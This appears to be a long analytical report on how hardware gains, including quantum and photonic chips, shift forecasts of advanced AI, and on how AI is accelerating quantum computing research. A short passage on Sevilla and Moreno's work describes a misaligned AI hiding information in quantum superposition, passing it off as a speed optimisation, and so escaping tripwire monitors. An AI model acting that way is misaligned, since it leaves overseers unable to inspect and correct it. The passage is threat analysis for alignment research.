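Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training a leading language model grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in price-performance implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds directly.

Estimates of software progress vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at the cost of running open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. For training, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a factor of about 3.5 a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That figure includes better training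 data as well as better algorithms.

The three factors multiply, so the table compares their logarithms to show how much each contributes.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share if software improves 3-fold | Share if software improves 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5 | 46% | 32% |
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 15% | 10% |
| Software efficiency | 3 or 10 | 40% | 58% |

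Even with the lower figure for software, price-performance accounts for only about a seventh of the growth in effective compute. If chips stopped improving and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 10.5-fold a year instead of 15.6-fold.

Measuring hardware by arithmetic per dollar can miss other improvements. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory, which arithmetic speed does not measure.

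The largest training run with a reasonably well-known size is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. Newer models have probably used more. An informal calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* suggests roughly 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The calculation starts from 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40 percent of their maximum speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028.

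This growth will be hard to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, but Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. Leading developers can outgrow the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it after about three years. Well before then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, their growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry can make chips.

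### Converting a hardware gain into years

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and a new chip suddenly multiplies it by *k*. Without the chip, the developer would have reached the same level after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*. The gain is therefore worth

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

A tenfold gain is worth ln 10 / ln *g* years, which is about 1.5 years if *g* is 4.5 and 5.7 years if *g* is 1.5. The table has a column of results for each of three situations. In the first, everything keeps growing at present rates, with software improving threefold a year. In the second, spending stays flat, which leaves *g* at about 4.5. In the third, only the chips improve.

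| One-off gain | Present rates (*g* = 15.6) | Flat spending (*g* = 4.5) | Only chips improve (*g* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11-fold | 2 weeks | 26 days | 3 months |
| 2-fold | 3 months | 5.5 months | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.5 years | 4.6 years | 17 years |

The choice of hardware matters most if other sources of progress run out. While spending rises and software improves quickly, a tenfold improvement in hardware brings advanced AI forward by less than a year, because developers would soon have reached the same level without it.

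The figures in the first column may be too low, because extra hardware could also speed up software progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments and that the supply of compute limits the number of experiments. In their model, a tenfold gain in hardware eventually improves software too, and the time saved depends only on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gain saves 1.4 years instead of 10 months.

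The formula also assumes that the new chip speeds up everything a developer does. A quantum processor that solves linear equations, or an optical chip that only multiplies matrices, would speed up just part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the total becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a quantum computer takes over 10 percent of the cost of training and does it instantly, for free. The other 90 percent still costs as much as before, so the overall gain is 1/0.9, or 1.11. At *g* = 4.5 this is worth less than a month. Even an infinitely fast processor has to take over 90 percent of the work to produce a tenfold gain.

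A technology that permanently speeds up hardware improvement saves more time the further away the goal is, while a one-off gain saves the same amount of time for every goal. If price-performance started doubling every year instead of growing by 49 percent, a level of effective compute that was ten years away would be nine years away at present rates of spending and software progress. With flat spending, the ten years would become 8.4, and if only chips were improving, they would become 5.8.

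### Manufacturing and adoption

A type of chip cannot affect training until developers have it in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers could once rent the hardware they needed almost immediately. Larger projects now need new data centres and chip factories, which take years to build. A gigawatt data centre alone takes about two years.

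Suppose a new chip has ten times the usual price-performance, but the factory can supply only enough to fill 1 percent of a developer's hardware budget. The developer's total compute rises by 9 percent, equivalent to about three weeks of growth at *g* = 4.5. If the new chip's share of the budget doubles every year, it takes nearly seven years to replace the old ones. By then, ordinary chips improving at 49 percent a year would be about 14 times better, so a new design with a tenfold lead today would fall behind unless it kept improving too.

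A new substrate is harder to deploy than an improved GPU, which can use the same factories, memory suppliers and programming tools as its predecessor. A photonic or quantum system would need much of its supply chain and software built from scratch.

### From brain comparisons to Cotra's biological anchors

Forecasters have long used hardware to predict advanced AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. He later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this method's record as surprisingly good compared with other forecasts of the time.

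The most detailed version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train, not just run, a system with human-like abilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she took a weighted average of five guesses based on comparisons such as the brain's computing capacity. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050.

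According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, her forecast of affordable computation multiplied the same three factors as above. Each grew exponentially at first and then levelled off:

- Price-performance doubled every 2.5 years and ended up a million times better by 2100.
- Spending on one training run rose to as much as 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The most expensive published run at the time had cost about $1 million.
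- Algorithms halved the computation needed for a task every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

Cotra called the hardware forecast probably the least informed part of the model. For the first 20 years or so, she imagined how price-performance might improve 144-fold without a new substrate. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Spreading development costs over longer periods, lowering profit margins and producing at larger scale would each contribute a factor of 2. *Transformative AI and Compute* names optical and quantum computing as possible successors to today's chips. According to the paper, the industry would be expected to switch if one of them becomes cheaper and more efficient. The paper recommends that forecasters keep estimating what each could gain within the next decade.

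With hindsight, Cotra's hardware assumptions were much closer to reality than her software assumptions. At her rate, price-performance improves 16-fold in ten years, compared with 54-fold at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a difference of a factor of 3.4. If algorithms halve the necessary computation every 2.5 years, they also improve 16-fold in ten years. At threefold a year, they improve 59,000-fold, about 3,700 times as much. The Epoch AI essay reports Scott Alexander's argument that underestimating software may have made her forecast more than a decade too late. Cotra has since moved her estimate much earlier, probably to the 2030s.

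### Forecasting models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models use measurements of what AI systems can do, so they rely less on comparisons with the brain. They still depend on a forecast of compute, and in most of them its growth slows around the end of the decade. The last column applies the conversion formula to the growth of compute alone, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

| Forecast | Growth of a leading developer's compute | Time saved by a 10-fold hardware gain |
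|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | 3.4-fold a year to the end of 2027 | 1.9 years |
| Lifland, May 2025 | 4.5-fold a year to 2027, falling to 1.55-fold by 2031 | 1.5 years, rising to 5.3 |
| METR, February 2026 | 2.6-fold a year to 2029, then 2-fold in 2030 and slowing further | 2.4 years, rising to 3.3 in 2030 |

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) divides growth in AI compute into its physical causes. Each year, chips become 1.35 times as efficient for a given area of silicon and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area, so the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold. A leading company also increases its share of that total by half each year, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold. Dean expected advanced packaging and fast memory to limit chip production until 2027. After that, he expected the supply of silicon wafers to limit it, slowing its annual growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold.

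Dean also considered what would happen if AI systems helped design chips in 2027. The average new chip would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 instead of 2.2 times, mostly because of specialised chips for running models. That 9 percent gain is worth about three weeks at *g* = 4.5.

Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimated that software was improving 6.3-fold a year, so it contributed slightly more than compute. He expected compute growth to slow between 2028 and 2031, and growth in the number of researchers to fall from 50 to 10 percent a year.

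The AI Futures Project, which also published the *AI 2027* scenario, used these estimates in its work. Its model extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the software tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. The model converts progress in time horizons into effective compute and then simulates how AI speeds up its own development. In most simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards general AI.

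The December 2025 version predicted a "superhuman coder" in December 2031, five years later than the project's earlier model under comparable assumptions. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the change. Another year comes from recognising that researchers need compute for experiments. The largest part, about two years, comes from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Hardware assumptions therefore matter in this model, but so do other assumptions that are at least as uncertain. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. Lifland thinks these could make a substantial difference within a year of AI research being fully automated, and partly for this reason he raised his estimate of the chance of rapid progress after that point.

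METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has only 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR is a group that tests the abilities of AI systems. In its model, the fraction of AI research that AI can do is

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/*CS*)^*v*),

where *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent *v* determines how quickly extra effective compute leads to more automation. With a value in the middle of METR's range, a tenfold gain at the halfway point would raise *f* from 50 to 69 percent. METR applies Amdahl's law here too. If humans still have to do the remaining tasks, 50 percent automation doubles the speed of research, and 69 percent makes it 3.2 times as fast.

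The model assumes that software currently improves fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and a tenfold gain equals about 11 months of growth. The median date for 99 percent automation is 2032. METR varied each parameter in turn and found that the results depend most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The other parameters had modest effects. The research note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Progress could stall if growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 while developers run out of new ways to turn resources into better performance.

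Neither model has a separate term for new kinds of hardware. A forecaster would have to count a photonic or quantum accelerator as extra compute, which would make sense only if it could speed up most of the work that a GPU does.

Expert surveys are too imprecise to detect effects of a year or two. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. The AI Futures Project notes that answers depended heavily on whether respondents had to estimate probabilities or years.

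### Are chips or researchers the bottleneck?

Better hardware speeds up both training and the discovery of new methods if AI research is limited by how many experiments researchers can run, but it helps much less if the limit is a shortage of good ideas.

Whitfill and colleagues give compute the most weight. They assume that a system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, that software progress depends only on the compute available for experiments, and that software becomes harder to improve as it gets better. In their model, after a short adjustment period, software progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons.

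The researchers tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within a family are trained in nearly the same way but with different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for how efficiently each model used its training data improved the fit. The researchers do not consider the result decisive, since it covers only two families. It also supports only the link between training compute and ability, and does not show that experiments are what limits software progress.

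Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth after about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. These forecasts assume that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so slower hardware progress would lengthen the delays and faster progress would shorten them.

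The Epoch AI essay gives a different reason to think that compute matters. Some software improvements work much better at larger scales. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network, the LSTM, when trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new algorithms may partly come from running a few good ones on more hardware.

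That extrapolation goes several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The essay also notes that AI systems improved considerably over a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. It still forecasts that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but gives a 15 percent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI can do all AI research.

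METR's model lies between these views. Researchers account for 12 to 35 percent of the combined weight of researchers and compute. With values in the middle of METR's ranges, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies research output by about 4.9, compared with only 1.6 for a tenfold increase in labour. Yet changing this weighting has little effect on the forecast date, because both inputs grow quickly in the model.

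The AI Futures Project pays more attention to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste gets more out of the same hardware. In 38 percent of its simulations, improvements in taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating after AI takes over all AI research. In its median case they would not, and further progress would depend more on additional compute.

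### Would AI's growing demand require quantum computers?

The idea that quantum computers could sustain AI's growth is older than modern deep learning. Grabowska and Gunia report that in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked superintelligence to computing power from quantum technology. Later writers, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, listed quantum computing among the technologies that might lead to an intelligence explosion. A common reason is that transistors cannot keep shrinking for ever, so continued exponential growth will eventually need another kind of hardware.

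This reason is weaker than it looks because smaller transistors contributed only a factor of 3 to the 5,000-fold gain that Bill Dally calculated for GPUs. Developers can also buy more chips or write better software. The argument depends, too, on the false assumption that a quantum computer is a faster general-purpose processor.

In *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020) base their case for quantum computing on AI's growing demand for computation. They cite a finding that the computation behind AI breakthroughs was doubling every 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law. They see four possible consequences: AI progress slows down, research becomes exponentially more expensive, new algorithms use fewer resources, or researchers find new sources of computing power. They doubt that spending can keep up for long. They think quantum computing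 might provide the exponential speedup needed to meet AI's demand, and that no other hardware could.

Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold, all of it on classical chips. The trend Gabor and colleagues cited would have meant roughly 800,000-fold growth over the same period. AI progress continued despite the slower growth because spending rose 3.5-fold a year and software became much more efficient.

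The argument also mixes two meanings of "exponential". AI's demand grows exponentially over time, while the advantage from an exponential quantum speedup grows exponentially with the size of a particular problem, such as the number of digits in a number to be factored. Such a speedup does not make every calculation faster by a growing factor each year. An exponential speedup in training neural networks would help meet the demand, but nobody has found one that works for large models under realistic conditions.

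Gabor and colleagues recognised that this was the hard part. Their "Holy Grail" is a quantum algorithm that replaces the whole loop of training, testing and adjusting a model, perhaps by carrying out all the training steps in superposition. None of the methods they surveyed came close to doing this. They added that modern AI needs so much data that the loop might never be removed.

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, recommend treating a quantum computer as a black-box accelerator. It may run known algorithms faster, but they do not expect it to provide new insight into intelligence or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think it could produce a compute overhang, in which existing algorithms can suddenly use much more computing power. Methods that had seemed too inefficient, such as brute-force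 search, might then become practical, which worries them because these methods may be harder to understand or less safe.

A compute overhang would have a larger effect than the same improvement spread over many years, because developers and regulators would have less time to respond. A thousandfold gain in everything AI developers do would deliver 2.5 years of growth at present rates in the time it took to deploy the machines. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project describes a similar effect with ordinary chips. If advanced AI arrives late, developers will already have huge amounts of hardware, and progress could be extremely fast once they find a method that works.

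Sevilla and Moreno expected little change to research on AI alignment. A safety argument that depends only on a system's goals and incentives applies equally to GPUs and qubits. Monitoring is a possible exception, because nobody can read a quantum state mid-calculation without disturbing it. A tripwire that inspects a system's internal state for signs of misbehaviour might therefore fail on a quantum subroutine. A misaligned system could also hide information in a superposition and claim it did so only for speed, whereas unexplained encryption on a classical computer would look suspicious. But overseers with quantum computers could make some checks that a classical AI system could not anticipate. All of this assumes that advanced AI would do important parts of its reasoning on qubits, which is much less likely than occasional calls to a quantum computer for chemistry or factoring.

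Sevilla and Moreno also asked whether quantum computers could improve conventional chips by simulating new materials. This is a more plausible way for quantum computing to affect AI broadly, because every calculation on the resulting chips could benefit. If this worked, price-performance would grow faster, after the usual delays in developing materials and building factories.

### How large would a surprise have to be?

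To bring advanced AI forward by two years, a surprise must produce a gain of *g*², according to the conversion formula. Amdahl's law then gives the minimum share of the work that the new hardware must take over, assuming it does that part instantly and at no cost.

| Situation | Gain needed to save two years | Share of the work it must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Everything grows at present rates | 240-fold | 99.6% |
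| Spending stays flat | 20-fold | 95% |
| Only chips improve | 2.25-fold | 56% |

At present rates of progress, a specialised accelerator almost certainly would not move forecasts much, because it would have to handle practically all of the training and experiments, including data processing and communication between chips. If progress slows severely, a chip that only doubles overall performance could bring advanced AI forward by nearly two years. Several conventional technologies might achieve that, such as faster memory for AI agents or more efficient arithmetic for training.

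Quantum computing could produce such a surprise only if someone found an algorithm that trains large networks on ordinary data in vastly fewer steps than any classical method, without needing an impractically large quantum memory. A modest improvement on existing proposals would not be enough, since the November 2026 estimate for quantum-enhanced training puts the crossover above 10²⁰ parameters. After such a discovery, engineers would have to build many fast fault-tolerant machines, but the designs planned for 2029 have only a few hundred logical qubits. If METR's median date of 2032 is roughly right, even a breakthrough next year would probably come too late to affect when AI automates AI research. It could matter if that automation comes ten or more years later than METR's date.

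A breakthrough of this kind would probably be visible well in advance, because theorists could publish the algorithm before anyone had a machine to run it. For a new conventional chip, the clearest early sign would be a developer using it to train a competitive model from start to finish at a much lower total cost. Record speeds on a single operation are weak evidence of such savings, because the rest of training may still run at the old speed.

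There is also a limit to what hardware alone could achieve. In a research note, METR guesses that a developer with infinite compute would still need days to weeks to reach superintelligence. That would be 100 to 1,000 times faster than the expected pace, but people would still have to decide what to run and work out how to use the results.

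## Is AI speeding up quantum computing more than quantum computing speeds up AI?

In 2026, AI models helped researchers correct quantum errors, design quantum circuits, keep the lasers in quantum hardware stable and settle an 18-year-old question about quantum speedups. Using quantum computers to improve AI is still mostly a plan, since nobody has shown that a quantum computer made a leading AI system more capable. If this continues, progress in AI will affect forecasts of useful quantum computers much more than quantum computers affect forecasts of AI.

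### The virtuous cycle

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues argued that AI and quantum computing could form a virtuous cycle. AI would improve quantum computers, which would produce data that improves AI, and the better AI would then design better quantum computers. Their review separates existing work from effects it labels speculative.

| Area | Existing work | Possible effects they call speculative |
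|---|---|---|
| Decoders for error correction | Neural networks decode a standard code almost as accurately as possible, up to moderate sizes | Codes that nobody can decode quickly today become usable |
| New codes | Reinforcement learning and AI agents have found efficient codes | Fault-tolerant machines arrive sooner and run much faster |
| Control of qubits | Learning programs shape control pulses and adjust them while error correction runs | Lower error rates in every component |
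| Applications | None reported | AI matches known quantum algorithms to problems in other fields |
| Training data for AI | Proofs and small experiments | Better AI models of molecules and materials, then other uses |

Only the last row describes quantum computers helping AI. Tomašev and colleagues think reliable data on a wide range of problems will probably require early fault-tolerant machines, which they say may be only a few years away.

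### How a neural decoder works

A decoder infers errors from which error checks have changed, but different errors can produce the same pattern of changes. In the three-qubit code described earlier, one check compares qubits 1 and 2, and another compares qubits 2 and 3. If only the first check changes, either qubit 1 has flipped or qubits 2 and 3 have both flipped. If each qubit flips independently 1 percent of the time, the single flip is 99 times as likely as the double flip.

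Now suppose that a hardware fault also makes qubits 2 and 3 flip together 2 percent of the time. The double flip becomes about twice as likely as the single one. A decoder that still assumes independent errors would "correct" qubit 1, which leaves all three qubits flipped and the stored value wrong. A neural decoder can learn about the fault from the machine's own data. It typically works like this:

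1. Developers train the network on simulated or real runs in which they know the stored value, so they can tell it whether each prediction was right.
2. During a computation, the quantum computer sends the decoder new check results in every cycle.
3. The network combines them with its summary of earlier cycles and estimates the probability that the logical value has flipped.
4. If the probability is above one half, the control software records a flip and reinterprets later readings. It usually doesn't need to touch the qubits.

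At each T gate, the program has to wait for the decoder. Suppose a superconducting chip produces a cycle of data every microsecond, and the decoder needs 1.5 microseconds to process it. After one second, the decoder is half a second behind. While the chip waits, it produces another half-second of data, which takes 0.75 seconds to decode. If the program runs one T gate after another, each wait is 1.5 times as long as the last, and the thirtieth lasts nearly 18 hours.

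Google's AlphaQubit (2024) was the first neural decoder to approach the best possible accuracy on surface codes up to intermediate sizes, a common choice of code for superconducting chips. AlphaQubit 2 (2025) extended the results to larger codes and to colour codes, the family that Quantinuum used for its Helios memory record. Tomašev and colleagues report that AlphaQubit 2 has a throughput faster than one microsecond per cycle. That prevents a growing backlog, although each answer may still take longer than a microsecond to arrive.

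Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) describes a neural decoder from April that has error rates up to 17 times lower than existing versions and runs thousands of times faster. On Helios, each step up in code distance cuts errors about 12-fold, so a 17-fold cut there would slightly exceed the gain from one step. Going from distance 7 to distance 9 takes 24 more data qubits per logical qubit, which a better decoder could make unnecessary. But the Harvard figure is a maximum and may not apply to a different machine and code.

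In October, the Helios team was decoding its results after each experiment. On 2 December, Quantinuum (2026) announced a computation on Helios in which a decoder running on NVIDIA hardware guided the machine as it ran. At seven points in the program, a measurement determined the next step, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible paths. The program used an error-correcting code that stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones but is harder to decode than simpler codes. In a separate test, decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. At that rate, a 100-layer program would still fail about half the time.

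Quantinuum does not describe this decoder as a neural network, so the experiment mainly shows that quantum computers benefit from chips built for AI. Speed was also easier to achieve than it would be on a superconducting machine, because cycles on Helios take milliseconds.

### Keeping the hardware running

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to hold and control single atoms. The lasers sometimes drift away from the right frequency, which stops the machine. Four QuEra specialists had spent three weeks writing a recovery program, but it could handle only the faults they had anticipated. QuEra and Anthropic then let Claude experiment on a test laser, changing the settings and measuring the results, sometimes overnight without supervision. According to *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026), the resulting system recovered the laser in 695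 of 700 trials, mostly in less than six seconds, compared with the five to ten minutes an expert needs.

The final product is an ordinary control program that doesn't call a language model. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* reports that QuEra has not yet installed it on working quantum processors.

Better control can have a large effect because error correction amplifies the improvement. If AI-tuned pulses halved the physical error rate of a machine already below the error-correction threshold, the logical error rate would fall 16-fold at code distance 7 and about 1,000-fold at distance 19.

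### Circuits designed by Claude

AI can also reduce the size of the machine a task requires. In October 2026, Andi Gu and colleagues at Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra published *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. They gave Claude Mythos 5 plain-language descriptions of eight routines used in larger quantum algorithms. Claude wrote each design as a Python program, a separate program checked and scored it, and Claude used the score to improve the next version.

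Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit only if two others are both 1, and it is one of the operations that take a lot of resources to run with error correction. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports reductions in this score ranging from 4.1-fold, for a chemistry routine, to more than 9,100-fold. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuits used both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs.

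The table gives the comparison for four of the routines. The molecular figures come from Alto Adige's *L’IA aiuta a semplificare i complessi algoritmi dei computer quantistici*. The two decoders are parts of decoded quantum interferometry, the optimisation algorithm that works by solving a decoding problem.

| Routine | Earlier design | Claude's design |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder for Hermitian codes | About 190,000 qubits | 2,395 qubits |
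| Decoder for Reed–Solomon codes | Google's previous circuit | 12 times fewer gates |
| Simulation of molecules | 252 qubits, about 6,000 gates | 142 qubits, just over 1,000 gates |
| Modular inversion, for elliptic curves | The design with the fewest qubits | 12 percent more qubits, 17 times fewer gates |

The 9,100-fold reduction in the first row includes a reduction in qubits of about 79-fold, so the number of gates must have fallen about 115-fold. The overall reduction may be this large partly because little work had gone into the earlier design. For modular inversion, the size of the reduction also depends on the choice of baseline. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other earlier designs used fewer gates than the one in the table, but many more qubits.

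Lupa.cz attributes the savings to new algorithmic structures rather than to adjusting individual gates. Modular inversion is one example. Quantum circuits must be reversible, so they can't erase intermediate results. A step that halves even numbers and leaves odd ones alone would turn both 6 and 3 into 3, so the circuit would need a record of whether it had halved the number to run backwards. Earlier circuits for a classical inversion method called divsteps stored such a record for every step. In a 53-hour run, Claude found a formula that recovers the record from numbers the circuit keeps anyway, and checked the formula in the proof language Lean.

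The Reed–Solomon decoder reserves 19 temporary qubits instead of the 665 needed for the worst case, so about one run in 10,000 needs more than 19 and fails.

Nobody has run any of these circuits on a quantum computer. The score also leaves out wiring, scheduling and the overhead of error correction, and tests on sampled inputs cannot guarantee that a circuit works for every input. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) explains that the researchers chose routines that ordinary computers can test efficiently. This gave Claude fast and reliable feedback. AI will probably find it harder to improve circuits whose behaviour only a quantum computer can check.

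Human researchers were already making large savings of this kind. Between 2017 and 2025, many groups reduced the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco, the cluster in the nitrogen-fixing enzyme, from 50 trillion to 340 million. AI may speed up that trend, and other teams are now using it in the same way. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses language models to improve the circuit for factoring a 2,048-bit number, a task that earlier estimates put at several billion hard operations. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) sets up a public competition with three benchmark circuits, including one for fusion research and one for chemistry.

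### New error-correcting codes

A search program for error-correcting codes proposes a set of checks, calculates how many logical qubits the code stores and how many errors it tolerates, and then changes the design. Good candidates often connect qubits that are far apart, which is difficult on a flat chip but easier with atoms or ions that can move. A usable code must also allow efficient gates, work when some qubits are missing, and have a decoder that processes error data as fast as the machine produces it.

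Researchers often consider only codes for which they know a fast and accurate decoder. If a neural network could learn to decode almost any code, researchers could search a much larger set. Tomašev and colleagues call this speculative, but they cite a March 2026 paper by Madelyn Cain and colleagues as an example of finding codes with AI agents. That paper's title gives 10,000 atomic qubits as enough to run Shor's algorithm, while the 2025 estimate for superconducting hardware was just under a million. The two figures assume different machines, so AI accounts for only part of the difference.

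Each new code also needs circuits that prepare and manipulate its logical qubits without spreading errors. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a language model that generates such circuits while a verification tool rejects faulty ones. Reinforcement learning can also find these circuits, but it must simulate orders of magnitude more candidates.

### How AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

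David Turturean, who works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, built a system in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together on the conjecture that enormous quantum speedups need structure. Some copies searched the literature, others proposed and tested ideas, and others supervised the work. Turturean reports that the copies began by trying to adapt known inequalities from probability theory to the problem. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day and then checked it in Lean.

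That proof showed that some bit has an influence of at least (*v*/*d*)²², where *v* is the variance and *d* the degree. For a variance of 0.1 and degree 10, this bound is only 10⁻⁴⁴. With further prompting, the models improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7, which raised the bound for the same example to 10⁻¹⁴. The model also wrote the first draft of the paper.

Four complexity theorists wrote a shorter explanation of the proof for experts. Aaronson said he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Turturean called it a negative result that lets researchers stop pursuing one approach.

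AI can make quantum computers easier to build, but it can also make them less useful by improving the classical methods they have to beat. For example, the AI-discovered algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the known quantum speedup on extremely large 3-SAT problems. If AI halves the time a quantum computer needs for a chemistry calculation but makes the best classical method ten times as fast, the quantum computer ends up further behind.

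### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

For three decades, Shor's algorithm has been the best-known mathematical threat to internet encryption. Governments began replacing vulnerable methods with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. AI running on ordinary chips is now another reason to speed up the switch.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of today's internet cryptography while testing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the companies see no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.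 Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had warned of a "significant threat".

OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and discovery dates, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. They also say the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods.

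Post-quantum methods are not automatically safe from AI either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Spiropulu and Neven doubted that AI would find a fast classical way to factor large numbers, and the December statement does not reveal whether it has. The statement also doesn't make Shor's algorithm obsolete. But if more organisations switch to post-quantum cryptography early, a code-breaking quantum computer will have fewer targets when it arrives, and governments will have one less reason to pay for it.

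### Does the loop close?

A feedback loop matters only if both halves are strong. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI speeds up quantum computing by *a* percent, and a 1 percent improvement in quantum computing improves AI by *b* percent. An initial gain in AI then grows by a factor of

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*).

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, the loop adds half a percent to the original gain. If both are 0.5, it adds a third. These values are invented, but the evidence so far suggests that *a* is clearly above zero and *b* is close to it.

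AI and quantum computing may first speed each other up in the building of quantum computers. Superconducting qubits have tiny defects whose origin physicists still debate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that better simulations could explain these defects and lead to better fabrication. A quantum computer could supply accurate data for an AI model of the material, and engineers could then use the model to help build a better quantum computer. This would speed up quantum computing without necessarily making AI more capable at anything else.

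Quantum data would probably improve AI in general only by leading to better chips. Suppose the first useful quantum calculations arrive in 2029, an AI model trained on them identifies a promising chip material in 2030, and manufacturers take another five years to adopt it. AI developers would then benefit in 2035, three years after METR's median date for near-complete automation of AI research.

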